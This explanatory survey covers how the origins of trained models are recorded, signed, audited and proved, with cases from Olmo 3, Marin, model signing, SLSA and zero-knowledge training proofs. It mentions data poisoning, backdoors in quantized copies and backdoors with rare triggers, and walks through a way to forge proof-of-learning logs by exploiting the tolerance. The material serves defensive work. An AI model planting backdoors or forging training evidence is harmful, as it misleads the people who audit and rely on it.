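# Provenance, auditing and forensic tools for machine-learning models and their training

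## What has to be traced in a trained model

A trained machine-learning model is stored as a set of large files of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights little by little as it processes data, and a computer that loads the finished files can answer questions, write code or operate other software. The weights contain no explicit record of where they came from. A model's provenance is its documented or inferred origin, and its lineage is the chain of data, code and earlier models that led to it. Auditors check a developer's account of that origin against evidence. Forensic investigators start with a suspect file or a harmful act and look for the cause.

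Both are needed partly because many people and organizations handle a model. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), which describes an Intel Labs framework for recording how models are made, lists some of the dangers: someone plants harmful examples in the data, a contractor skips training steps to save money, or a service runs a smaller model than its customers expect. Plain mistakes also matter, and they include some of the best-documented cases.

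### From raw text to a working agent

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually full account of how the Allen Institute for AI makes a language model. It describes each stage for a family of models whose data, code and logs are all public. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, is a good example of what has to be traced.

The team first collected web text, academic PDFs and other sources and removed duplicates, which left a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It then drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from the pool, in chosen proportions and with some material repeated. This stage produced the pool, the mix and the filtering code.

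In each step of pretraining, which starts from random weights, the program predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight model took 5.5 trillion tokens and up to 1,024 GPUs, the parallel processors on which most training runs. It left a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights, each saved at one moment of training), the configuration files and a log of the error over time. Two shorter stages followed, the first on material chosen for mathematics, code and reasoning and the second on long documents. The team ran the first of these stages twice in parallel and then merged models, so even the base model did not come from a single continuous run.

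Fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller or more specific dataset. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse ones. Each round adds a dataset and a checkpoint to trace. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the better answers came from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and the worse ones from its much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Both Qwen models are therefore part of Olmo 3's lineage, although Olmo 3's model file contains none of their weights.

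In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ettinger and colleagues used rules to compare mathematical answers with a reference, ran code against test cases, used small functions to check whether answers followed instructions, and had Qwen 3 32B rate open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1. The artefacts from this stage are the prompts (roughly 100,000), the graders, the scored answers and more checkpoints. An investigator needs the graders as much as the data, since a faulty grader rewards wrong answers and the model learns to give them.

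At release, an open developer uploads the weights to a public repository with a description, while a closed one keeps the weights private and sells access to the model's answers. Deployed models are increasingly used as agents that run commands and edit files. Each run can leave a transcript, a record of its messages, reasoning and tool calls. Some developers also keep such records during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, describes a platform that logs every command an agent issues in its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), together with the result. Engineers can trace each change to its origin and replay the session.

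### Four questions

Even careful users can be wrong about whether a model file is the one its maker released. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examines checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The repository names the run that produced the final checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight model. Yet the hashes (short fingerprints computed from the files) of the main published version do not match those of that run's last checkpoint, and the difference may have affected performance at the start of the next training stage. The cause may well be innocent, but a user who had not compared the hashes would have studied one model and reported on another. As a precaution, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives the hash of the exact snapshot for every open checkpoint it uses.

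*What went into it?* This can be hard to establish, as Marin, a project that trains models in public, found with its own 32-billion-weight model. In one version of the last training phase, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison on GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics. The engineers found that a bundle of training data had contained the test questions. The score fell rather than rose because the model had seen the questions in a different format from the one in the test. The engineers had already corrected the code to leave out the file with the questions, but the run used a cached copy of the older dataset that was still on the cluster. Anyone who read only the corrected code would have concluded that the test questions were absent.

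*What changed between two versions?* A developer whose updated model shows a new behavior wants to know whether new data, a new grader, a new setting or chance produced it. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that two runs of one configuration can produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model may fail on individual examples that the earlier version got right.

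*What happened in this incident?* This question concerns a single run. If an agent deletes a company's database, the investigator has to establish which version of the model was running, what instructions and permissions it had, and what it did in what order. The investigator cannot determine any of this from the weights alone.

### Why ordinary software tools fall short

Software developers have worked on a similar problem for over a decade. A compiler turns source code into the program a machine runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. Debian and other distributors of free software have put a lot of work into this, because an attacker who controls the build server could otherwise add something to the program that is not in the source.

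Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that trained models break the correspondence this method relies on. He counts at least seven things that jointly determine a model's behaviour: the training code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the underlying software, the hardware and the resulting weights. If a developer publishes only the weights or only the code, outsiders cannot check that the code produced the weights.

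They also cannot check a model by reading its weights. A programmer can compare two versions of a source file line by line and see what a change does, but comparing two sets of weights yields billions of small numerical differences, none of which has a meaning that a person could look up. Hatta concludes that only the procedure can be audited, by verifying that the claimed inputs produce the claimed output.

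That check runs into a difficulty of its own, because training seldom repeats exactly. The root of the trouble is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each 0.4 disappears in rounding.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, since 100.8 rounds up.

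A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware and software. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) defines a computation as deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine, and as reproducible, in a stricter sense, if it also does so on different kinds of machine. Many frameworks offer determinism, but reproducibility in this stricter sense is rare because different GPU designs need not use the same order of operations, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes. Random-number generators also differ between manufacturers, and with conventional data loaders, changing the number of machines changes the order in which the model receives its data.

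These discrepancies start in the last digit and grow, because each training step builds on the weights from the step before. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing one bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. An auditor who repeats an honest developer's training recipe on other hardware will therefore almost certainly get different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of dishonesty.

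Engineers can remove much of this variation. DeepSeek rewrote its core routines to add in a fixed order, so that training would be reproducible and the model's results would match bit for bit between training and use, and reports little loss of speed. Donaghy and colleagues went further and trained a small model whose steps give identical bits on several makes of processor, at about five times the cost of optimised standard software. Even then, repeating a full training run is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-weight model took 56 days and roughly $2.75 million of computing.

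A finished model's outputs are easier to reproduce than its training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results for identical inputs once hardware type, software, number format and the division of work between processors are all fixed. When those conditions vary, results can differ substantially. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a model with 7 billion weights whose accuracy changed by up to nine percentage points depending on batch size, GPU count and GPU generation.

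Tracing is also harder because the recipe changes during training. Marin's 32-billion-weight model is the best-documented example. It was trained in the summer of 2025, and one person kept the run going on most days, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Its engineers changed hardware at steps 18,500 and 21,010 and adjusted the batch size to fit. At about step 56,400 they lowered the cap on the gradient, the computed correction that drives each step, from 1.0 to 0.2. They added another safeguard at about step 72,200, then accidentally switched it off for several thousand steps. At step 80,000 they changed the architecture and continued from the existing weights. They also ran the last phase twice and discarded the first attempt, whose training data contained test questions.

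Other teams report similar changes. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the developers of a French-English model family changed the data mixture and the learning rate whenever test scores stalled. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes a run in which an interruption reset the position in the data, and the last 8% of training used a slightly smaller corpus than the rest. Some changes happen automatically. DeepSeek's system rolls training back a short way when the error jumps.

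Reinforcement learning adds further changes that have to be recorded as they happen, because a published recipe cannot capture them. For tasks that are hard to check by rule, DeepSeek uses the model being trained as its own grader and trains its grading along with its answers, so the grading standard changes during the run. Ettinger and colleagues replace the weights while answers are still being generated, which makes training up to four times faster. A single answer may then come from several successive versions of the model, in which case it cannot be attributed to one checkpoint.

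### The building blocks of a trustworthy record

Many teams already use experiment trackers, programs that store the settings and results of each run. Spoczynski and colleagues observe that these records are typically unauthenticated, so an outsider cannot tell whether someone edited an entry afterwards. A few tools from cryptography and chip design address that weakness.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3, although the two inputs differ by a single bit. Because of this sensitivity, a hash can show that two files are identical but not that they are similar. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash as completely as retraining would.

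A digital signature ties a file to a person or organisation. The signer computes it from the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Model signing applies this to weight files. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made an artefact, for instance that a given program and dataset produced a given checkpoint. The statement is tied to the artefact by the artefact's hash. The signature shows who made the statement but doesn't establish that it is true.

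An append-only log is a record that lets people add entries but not change or remove them without detection. In a simple design, each entry contains the hash of the one before. Suppose entry 41 of a training log reads "gradient cap lowered to 0.2" and entry 42 contains the hash of entry 41. If someone later changes 0.2 to 0.3, the hash of entry 41 no longer matches the copy in entry 42. Updating entry 42 to match breaks its link with entry 43, and so on to the end of the log. A forger who controls the whole log could recompute every entry, so an outside party needs to hold a recent hash for comparison.

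Trusted hardware is a processor that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. It lets an outsider rely less on the machine's operator and more on the chip's manufacturer. That trust has limits. For example, Spoczynski and colleagues combine such hardware with signatures and public logs in their framework, but they do not consider physical attacks on the equipment.

### Evidence made in advance and evidence recovered afterwards

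Records, proofs of training and activity logs all have to be made before anyone needs them, and they depend heavily on the people who make them. If nobody stored the dataset or the transcript, it cannot be supplied later, and a signature protects a false entry as securely as a true one. Marin's contaminated run shows how even a record made in good faith can mislead. A signed copy of the corrected code would have passed every check and pointed to the wrong data. A hash of the files that the run actually read would have exposed the discrepancy.

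Other evidence comes from examining the model itself, its answers or its data after the fact. What an investigator can do depends on whether they have access to the weights and internals (white-box access) or only to the answers (black-box access). These tests can work without the maker's cooperation, but they usually yield only probabilities. They can falsely link two unrelated models or miss a real relationship, and further training or deliberate disguise can weaken the traces they rely on.

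In practice investigators often need both. The Marin engineers began with an odd test score, noticed that it depended heavily on the format of the questions, and suspected contamination. They could not tell from the score which file was responsible, but they were able to find out because the old dataset was still in the cache.

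## Signed records of how a model was made

If a signed record had been made during Marin's run, less would have depended on luck. Since 2025, publishers have had a common format for the simplest such record, a signature over a model's files. Several groups are trying to extend it to cover the data, code and machines used to make the model.

### Signing the files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software on 4 April 2025. Developers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, point out that the team that trains a model usually does not deploy it, and that nothing on a public repository shows whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended. In June the foundation published the signature format as the OpenSSF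 Model Signing (OMS) specification, so that other tools could read and write it.

Publishers can sign with an ordinary key or certificate. The default route goes through Sigstore, an open-source signing service that spares them from guarding a secret key for years. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software's documentation, and Sigstore's own announcement, the procedure runs as follows:

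1. The program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated training job identifies itself. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a fresh key and soon expires.
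4. The program signs the manifest with that key and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
5. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public append-only log and returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. Before loading the model, a user states which identity should have signed it. The program checks the signature, the identity and the log entry, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

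*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single signature covers the whole manifest. The check therefore also fails if an attacker swaps the tokenizer but leaves the weights alone. The user's part in step 6 matters as much as the cryptography, because an impostor can produce a valid signature under their own name.

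The proof in step 5 stays small even when the log is huge, because the log is a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, someone who holds A and the root can confirm that A is in the log using only two more values, the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D. In a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes.

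The log also protects publishers, but only if someone monitors it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that if a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in public, where the company can notice it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes a further limitation, which is that the log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it.

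NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To check a model, a user downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the open-source tool. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with the catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature covers the copy in the catalogue but not anything that happened at Meta.

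A prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signs each model under the uploader's account during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) presents this as a way to tell a model from Meta apart from one uploaded by a spoofed account. Because the model is signed only at upload, the signature cannot show that the files are unchanged since training. Mihai Maruseac of Google, who leads the signing project, recommends signing a model at training and verifying it at every use.

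Publishers sign models, but the signature check when a server downloads a model is still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Sigstore offers an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. The add-on automatically verifies a model before the program that uses it starts, but only if an operator has labelled that program for it.

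### From the files to their history

Publishers can record the data and code behind a model in the format of in-toto, a project for recording the steps of a software supply chain. A signature over the model's files doesn't provide this information by itself. An in-toto statement pairs the hash of an artefact (the subject) with a claim about that artefact (the predicate). OMS signatures already use this format. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean notes that training records and lists of components also fit it, so one set of tools could handle all of them.

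How far to trust such a record depends on who produced it and how. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework from ordinary software, grades this on a scale from 0 to 3. The build in question is the process that turns source code into a program, and its counterpart for a model is the training run. SLSA's *Build* page sets out these levels:

| Level | What the publisher provides | What it guards against |
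|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the artefact was built, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Honest mistakes |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service generates and signs | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates runs and keeps the signing key away from users' code | Tampering during the build |

A level 1 record is very easy to forge. At level 2 the service signs the record, so a developer can no longer simply edit it.

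Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, object that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook what is peculiar to AI, such as the lineage of data. They propose six kinds of training claim, which the developer signs and ties to the hash of the finished model:

- the datasets, with their versions or hashes and the rules for sampling from them;
- the training scripts, configuration and code versions;
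- the software environment, including the versions of important libraries;
- the main settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds;
- the type of processor, with its drivers and tools;
- the start and end times, a checksum of the training logs and the hashes of the output files.

These claims nearly match the seven factors that Hatta says determine a model. The main difference is that the claims record the random seeds rather than the numbers a run draws. If a run's recipe changed partway through, as Marin's did, each segment would also need its own set of claims.

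Tan and colleagues add six release claims about safe use, covering the model's identity, its file format, any embedded code, the results of malware scans, basic evaluations and the permissions the model needs. A gate at the entrance to a company's systems would check both sets, then allow the model, block it or quarantine it. In their walkthrough, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code on loading. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If a trial run in a sandbox then shows unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model. Tan and colleagues include a plan for testing this proposal but have not yet measured how well it works.

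Buyers also need a searchable overview. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that went into a system. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, whose version 1.7 became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). In CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, an example record for a text-to-speech model refers to the training dataset by an identifier and lists an earlier speech model as its ancestor. It also links to the earlier model's own bill of materials, and a reader can follow such links back from model to model.

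In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on what such a list should contain. Their guidance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) includes hashes of models and datasets, the origin and processing of the data, the author's signature, and any earlier models used for fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). By that definition, a list for Olmo 3 should probably name the two Qwen models that supplied its example answers. The guidance is voluntary, and an author without access to the model file may enter its hash as unknown. The working group warns that a bill of materials is not enough to secure a supply chain unless it feeds into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

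### One model through the chain

In this invented example, a company called Harrow fine-tunes an open model to draft replies to insurance claims, and an insurer, Northgate, wants to use the fine-tuned model. The example uses four-character hashes for brevity.

1. Harrow downloads the base model, verifies the publisher's signature and notes the hash, 7c1e.
2. An employee removes customers' names from 40,000 old letters. The resulting dataset has the hash b90a, and Harrow signs a statement that it contains no names.
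3. A hosted training service runs the job and signs a record of it: base model 7c1e, dataset b90a and version 52 of the script went in, and model e44d came out.
4. Harrow signs the files of e44d through Sigstore and publishes a bill of materials that names the base model, the dataset and the licence.
5. Northgate's gate recomputes the hash, confirms that Harrow signed it and follows the record back to b90a and 7c1e. Everything matches, so the gate admits the model.

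If someone at a hosting company replaces the weights on the way, the hash changes and the gate blocks the model. If Harrow leaves out the statement about the dataset, the gate holds the model until a person reviews it.

But if the employee overlooked 300 letters, every hash still matches, every signature is still valid, and the gate admits a model trained on customers' names. The record becomes useful only when one of those names turns up in a reply. Northgate can then follow the chain from e44d to b90a, and Harrow can search that exact dataset if it kept a copy.

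### What the prototypes measured

Spoczynski and colleagues built a working chain of this kind in Atlas. A program that runs alongside the training job hashes all of the job's inputs and outputs. The job runs in trusted hardware on an Intel processor, and the program signs its record with a key that the hardware generates. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace the finished model back to the data. The records go into an extended version of Sigstore's log.

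The Intel team tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one for the language model BERT and one for a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Keeping the records added less than 8% overhead to training, and caching earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. The team describes these measurements as preliminary. A larger limitation is that Atlas protects data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but support for attestation on GPUs, where nearly all the training of large models happens, was still a problem.

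*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that keeps records of individual training examples. It logs whether each example was used for training or testing, when it was used and which version of the model was training at the time. It also estimates how much the example influenced particular predictions. At intervals, FG-Trac puts the log entries in a Merkle tree and writes the root to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. In a trial with brain scans, the system could retrieve the role of a participant's scan in training and the last epoch (a full pass through the data) that included it, using only the participant's pseudonymous identifier.

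How much logging slowed training depended heavily on the model. On a small image classifier with 60,000 pictures, logging lengthened the average epoch by less than 2%, from 9.31 to 9.47 seconds, and accuracy went from 76.4% to 76.2%. On two medical datasets with a more complex model, epochs took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long, partly because of the influence estimates.

The logs look small enough to store even for large training runs. Training the image classifier for 100 epochs produced 1.2 gigabytes of logs, or about 200 bytes each time the program used an image. At that rate, a pretraining run that read five billion documents once would produce about a terabyte. The influence estimates would be much harder to scale up, because the computation they require grows with the number of examples multiplied by the number of weights. FG-Trac also assumes an honest operator, since someone who switches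 off the logging before the entries reach the ledger leaves no record to check.

### Evidence that has gone stale

Rerunning every test after every change takes a lot of computation, so teams reuse earlier results. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) measured how often this goes wrong in 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that divides a pipeline into stages such as data preparation, training and evaluation. Developers declare what each stage depends on, and DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or a declared dependency changes. The researchers replayed 38,083 commits (saved changes) and compared the declared dependencies with the code each stage actually imports and the configuration files it names.

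Reusing earlier results avoided 83.4% of stage runs. But in 3.3% of commits, at least one stage kept an old result even though its code or settings had changed, and 31% of the projects had this problem at least once. The researchers checked 40 of these cases by hand and found that the undeclared dependency was real in 36 and that the change had plausibly altered the result in 14. At that rate, about 1.2% of all commits relied on a result that was probably out of date in a way that mattered. Evaluation stages had the highest share of stale reused results, at 4.9%, which matters because people use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model.

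One of the projects is the model that the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes for tax. In January 2024 its developers corrected a line in the evaluation script that capped estimated values at 1 when it should have kept them from falling below 1. The script used these values to compute statistics on how fairly the model treats different properties. Nobody had declared the script as a dependency, so DVC's standard command would have kept the old statistics after the correction. The replay found stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before the developers declared their scripts in August 2024, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards. Marin's cached dataset caused a similar problem.

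Signatures alone give little protection. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested three designs of release gate against nine faults and manipulations, including an edited test result, a report from a different deployment and a team that certified its own work. A gate that relied on the scheduling program stopped one of the nine, and a gate that only verified signatures stopped three. The full gate stopped eight because it also checked who was entitled to sign, which version and use the evidence described, and how old the evidence was. All three gates missed an undeclared dependency, since the evidence was valid for every declared input.

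The remedy with the least overhead was to add each stage's imported code to its declarations automatically. This reduced the share of affected commits to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of stage runs. Rerunning a random tenth of the reused stages and declaring each missing dependency this revealed reduced the problem by only 22%.

These rates may not hold in industry, since many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments. There is also little direct confirmation. The researchers tried to rerun 40 of the flagged cases, but only three finished with stable results, and the output had changed in one of those three.

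### Valid signatures on false statements

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files its maker signed. The copy stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and a third party has usually made it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for such copies. An outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data for up to 148 of them. None recorded the compiler, processor type and rounding settings needed to repeat the conversion from the record alone.

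Signing the quantized file would not solve this, because a dishonest converter can sign a copy that contains a backdoor. To check that a copy is faithful, a user has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes, or rely on trusted hardware that attests to the conversion.

Better records would make the comparison feasible. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied a compiler setting and, where necessary, the precision used for each part of the model, which the descriptions had left out. They then reproduced seven of the eight files they tried, bit for bit. But even a perfect match shows only that the copy is faithful, and a faithful copy will include any backdoor in the original weights.

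The same limit applies to the rest of the chain. Harrow's statement about its letters was false, and the signature preserved it unchanged. Trusted hardware can confirm that a given program read dataset b90a, but not that b90a contains no names. Even a complete and truthful history does not make a model safe. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger. Mathematical and hardware proofs of training address the narrower question of whether the claimed computation took place.

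Defenders of signing reply that investigators can at least trace a false signed claim to its signer. Maruseac argues that if every claim about a model were tamper-proof and tied to an identity, investigators could inspect the supply chain as soon as an incident occurred. SLSA's levels also rely partly on deterrence. A level 2 record may be easy to forge, but forging it takes a deliberate act, which deters people who could lose their jobs or face legal trouble. Harrow cannot plausibly deny having made its statement about the letters, and a log entry would show when Harrow made it.

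This is a good argument when the signer has something to lose, as a company with customers and a legal address does. But Sigstore will also issue a certificate to the owner of a throwaway account, who has very little at stake. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, although the record makes them easier to trace. Omissions are a harder problem, because a publisher worried about liability can sign the files and leave a problematic dataset out of the record without making a false claim. Buyers can respond by refusing models with incomplete records, which is the purpose of the quarantine in Tan and colleagues' gate.

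## Mathematical and hardware proofs of a training run

In the example of Harrow and Northgate, the insurer could check who had signed the training record, but it had to trust the training service's claim that the run happened as described. Developers can provide stronger evidence by keeping enough material for a verifier to repeat parts of the run, producing a mathematical proof of the computation, or training on a processor that signs a report of what it ran. So far these methods work on small models or small pieces of training, and no developer has proved a complete frontier run.

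### Repeating parts of the run

Repeating an entire run to verify it takes as much computation as the original training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes repeating only a sample. The developer saves checkpoints during training and combines their hashes with those of the data in a Merkle tree. The verifier then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and checks that the results give the same root hash.

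Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed a more tolerant version in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to settle who had trained a stolen model, and to let a developer check training work done by others. Their method has three steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and records the settings and the data used since the last one.
2. The verifier loads one of the checkpoints and repeats the training up to the next.
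3. The verifier measures the distance between the result and the stored checkpoint, and accepts the segment if the distance is small enough.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition in the last step as d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε, where θᵢ is a checkpoint, xᵢ is the data used next, g is the training procedure and d is the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε allows for rounding differences between machines.

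The main burden on the developer is storing the checkpoints. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes 140 GB per checkpoint, so 1,000 checkpoints take 140 TB. To resume training faithfully, the verifier also needs the optimiser state, the running averages that determine the size of each update. The widely used AdamW optimiser keeps two of these per weight. At 4 bytes each, they add 560 GB to every checkpoint, which brings the total for 1,000 checkpoints to 700 TB. Saving fewer checkpoints would take less space, but the verifier would have to repeat more steps for each check. In a run of 100,000 steps, 1,000 checkpoints are 100 steps apart, and repeating ten of these segments takes about 1% of the original computation.

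Jia and colleagues expected that forging a training log would take at least as much computation as honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) disputes this. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues note in *SciCheck* (2026) that attackers can build logs that pass the check with less computation than training requires.

A thief can exploit the tolerance to forge a training record. Suppose the thief has a model's final weights, which lie at a distance of 100 from some random starting point, and the tolerance is 0.1. The thief invents 2,000 checkpoints in a straight line from the starting point to the final weights, each 0.05 from the last, and declares a learning rate so low that training barely moves the weights. A verifier who repeats any segment ends up almost where it began, which is within 0.1 of the next checkpoint, so every segment passes even though the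 thief did no training.

Nguyen and colleagues divide the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, which would expose this trick because the error would be as large as the movement. They also stop the developer from preparing only the segments a verifier will check. At the end of each epoch, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree of its checkpoints before a random draw selects the segments. The developer can then delete the other checkpoints, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

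SciCheck was tested on three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. It also compares the statistics of each run with those of an honest one, but fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics passed every statistical test tried. Only repeating the computation exposed them. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times the computing resources of one retraining, mostly because the verifier also trains a reference model. That overhead would defeat the purpose of using SciCheck on a large language model.

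Sampling also requires developers to show the verifier data and weights that they usually keep secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) raises this problem and proposes checks of this kind for enforcing rules on large training runs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that needs less computation. Language models temporarily overfit to text they have just been trained on, so they predict it unusually well. A verifier can check whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the batches that the developer claims came just before it.

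The test works poorly against a developer who adds undeclared data, because the declared batches still leave traces. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, confirmed this weakness in experiments and built a system that detects additions more reliably. At every update, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and records a hash of the result as a small summary of the weights. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates during the run, while the weights are still available, so it does not need a large store of checkpoints.

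Liu and Sharma ran the system on models with up to 2.02 billion weights, where it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. These timing runs covered 100 million tokens on two GPUs, a tiny fraction of a real pretraining run. The system depends on a signing program with deliberately obscured code that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot copy or imitate this program. A developer who did could sign a record of a run that never took place.

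If training repeats bit for bit, the verifier can drop the tolerance. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that making training exactly repeatable adds 1.6–8.2% to training time for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. The slowdown can be much greater for larger models, because developers often split their individual layers across several GPUs, and the existing repeatable settings for that arrangement cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 64–89%.

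### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For training, the statement is roughly that the developer knows a dataset and a set of weights that each match a given fingerprint, called a commitment, and that a given training program produced those weights from that dataset. The verifier sees neither the data nor the weights. Like a hash, a commitment ties the developer to specific contents, but the developer can also prove facts about those contents.

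To make such a proof, the developer writes each training step as a set of equations and shows that all of them hold. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum without adding up its terms. Take f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy, and suppose the developer claims that the four values of f with x and y each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 9.

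1. The developer adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 5x + 2. The verifier checks that this formula gives 2 at x = 0 and 7 at x = 1, which add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, where the formula gives 22. The developer sends f(4, y), which is 14y + 4. Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 18, which add up to 22.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, where the new formula gives 74, and confirms that f(4, 5) is indeed 74.

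A developer who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so at a random x the wrong formula almost certainly gives a wrong value. The developer then has to defend this second false claim, which fails the check in the last step. Real systems choose x and y from an enormous range of numbers, so a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. A sum of a million terms takes only about 20 rounds. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the developer proves that every input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

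Sun, Bai and colleagues applied such proofs to deep-learning training in *zkDL* (2023). *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves successive steps of gradient descent without requiring the developer to fix the number of steps in advance. With ZkAudit, also from 2024, a developer who has proved the training can then answer an auditor's questions about the hidden data or model, such as whether the dataset contains a particular example, and prove that each answer is correct.

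Later systems can handle language models by proving only LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices added to them. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves all the calculations in a LoRA step for models with up to 13 billion weights.

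Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, extend the proof to a whole LoRA run and to rules about its data. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting model, a commitment to the dataset and a description of the training program. The proof for each step then shows that the batch came from that dataset and that the update followed the program. It can also enforce a quota, such as a limit of 5% on medical examples. The system merges all the step proofs into a single proof of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds.

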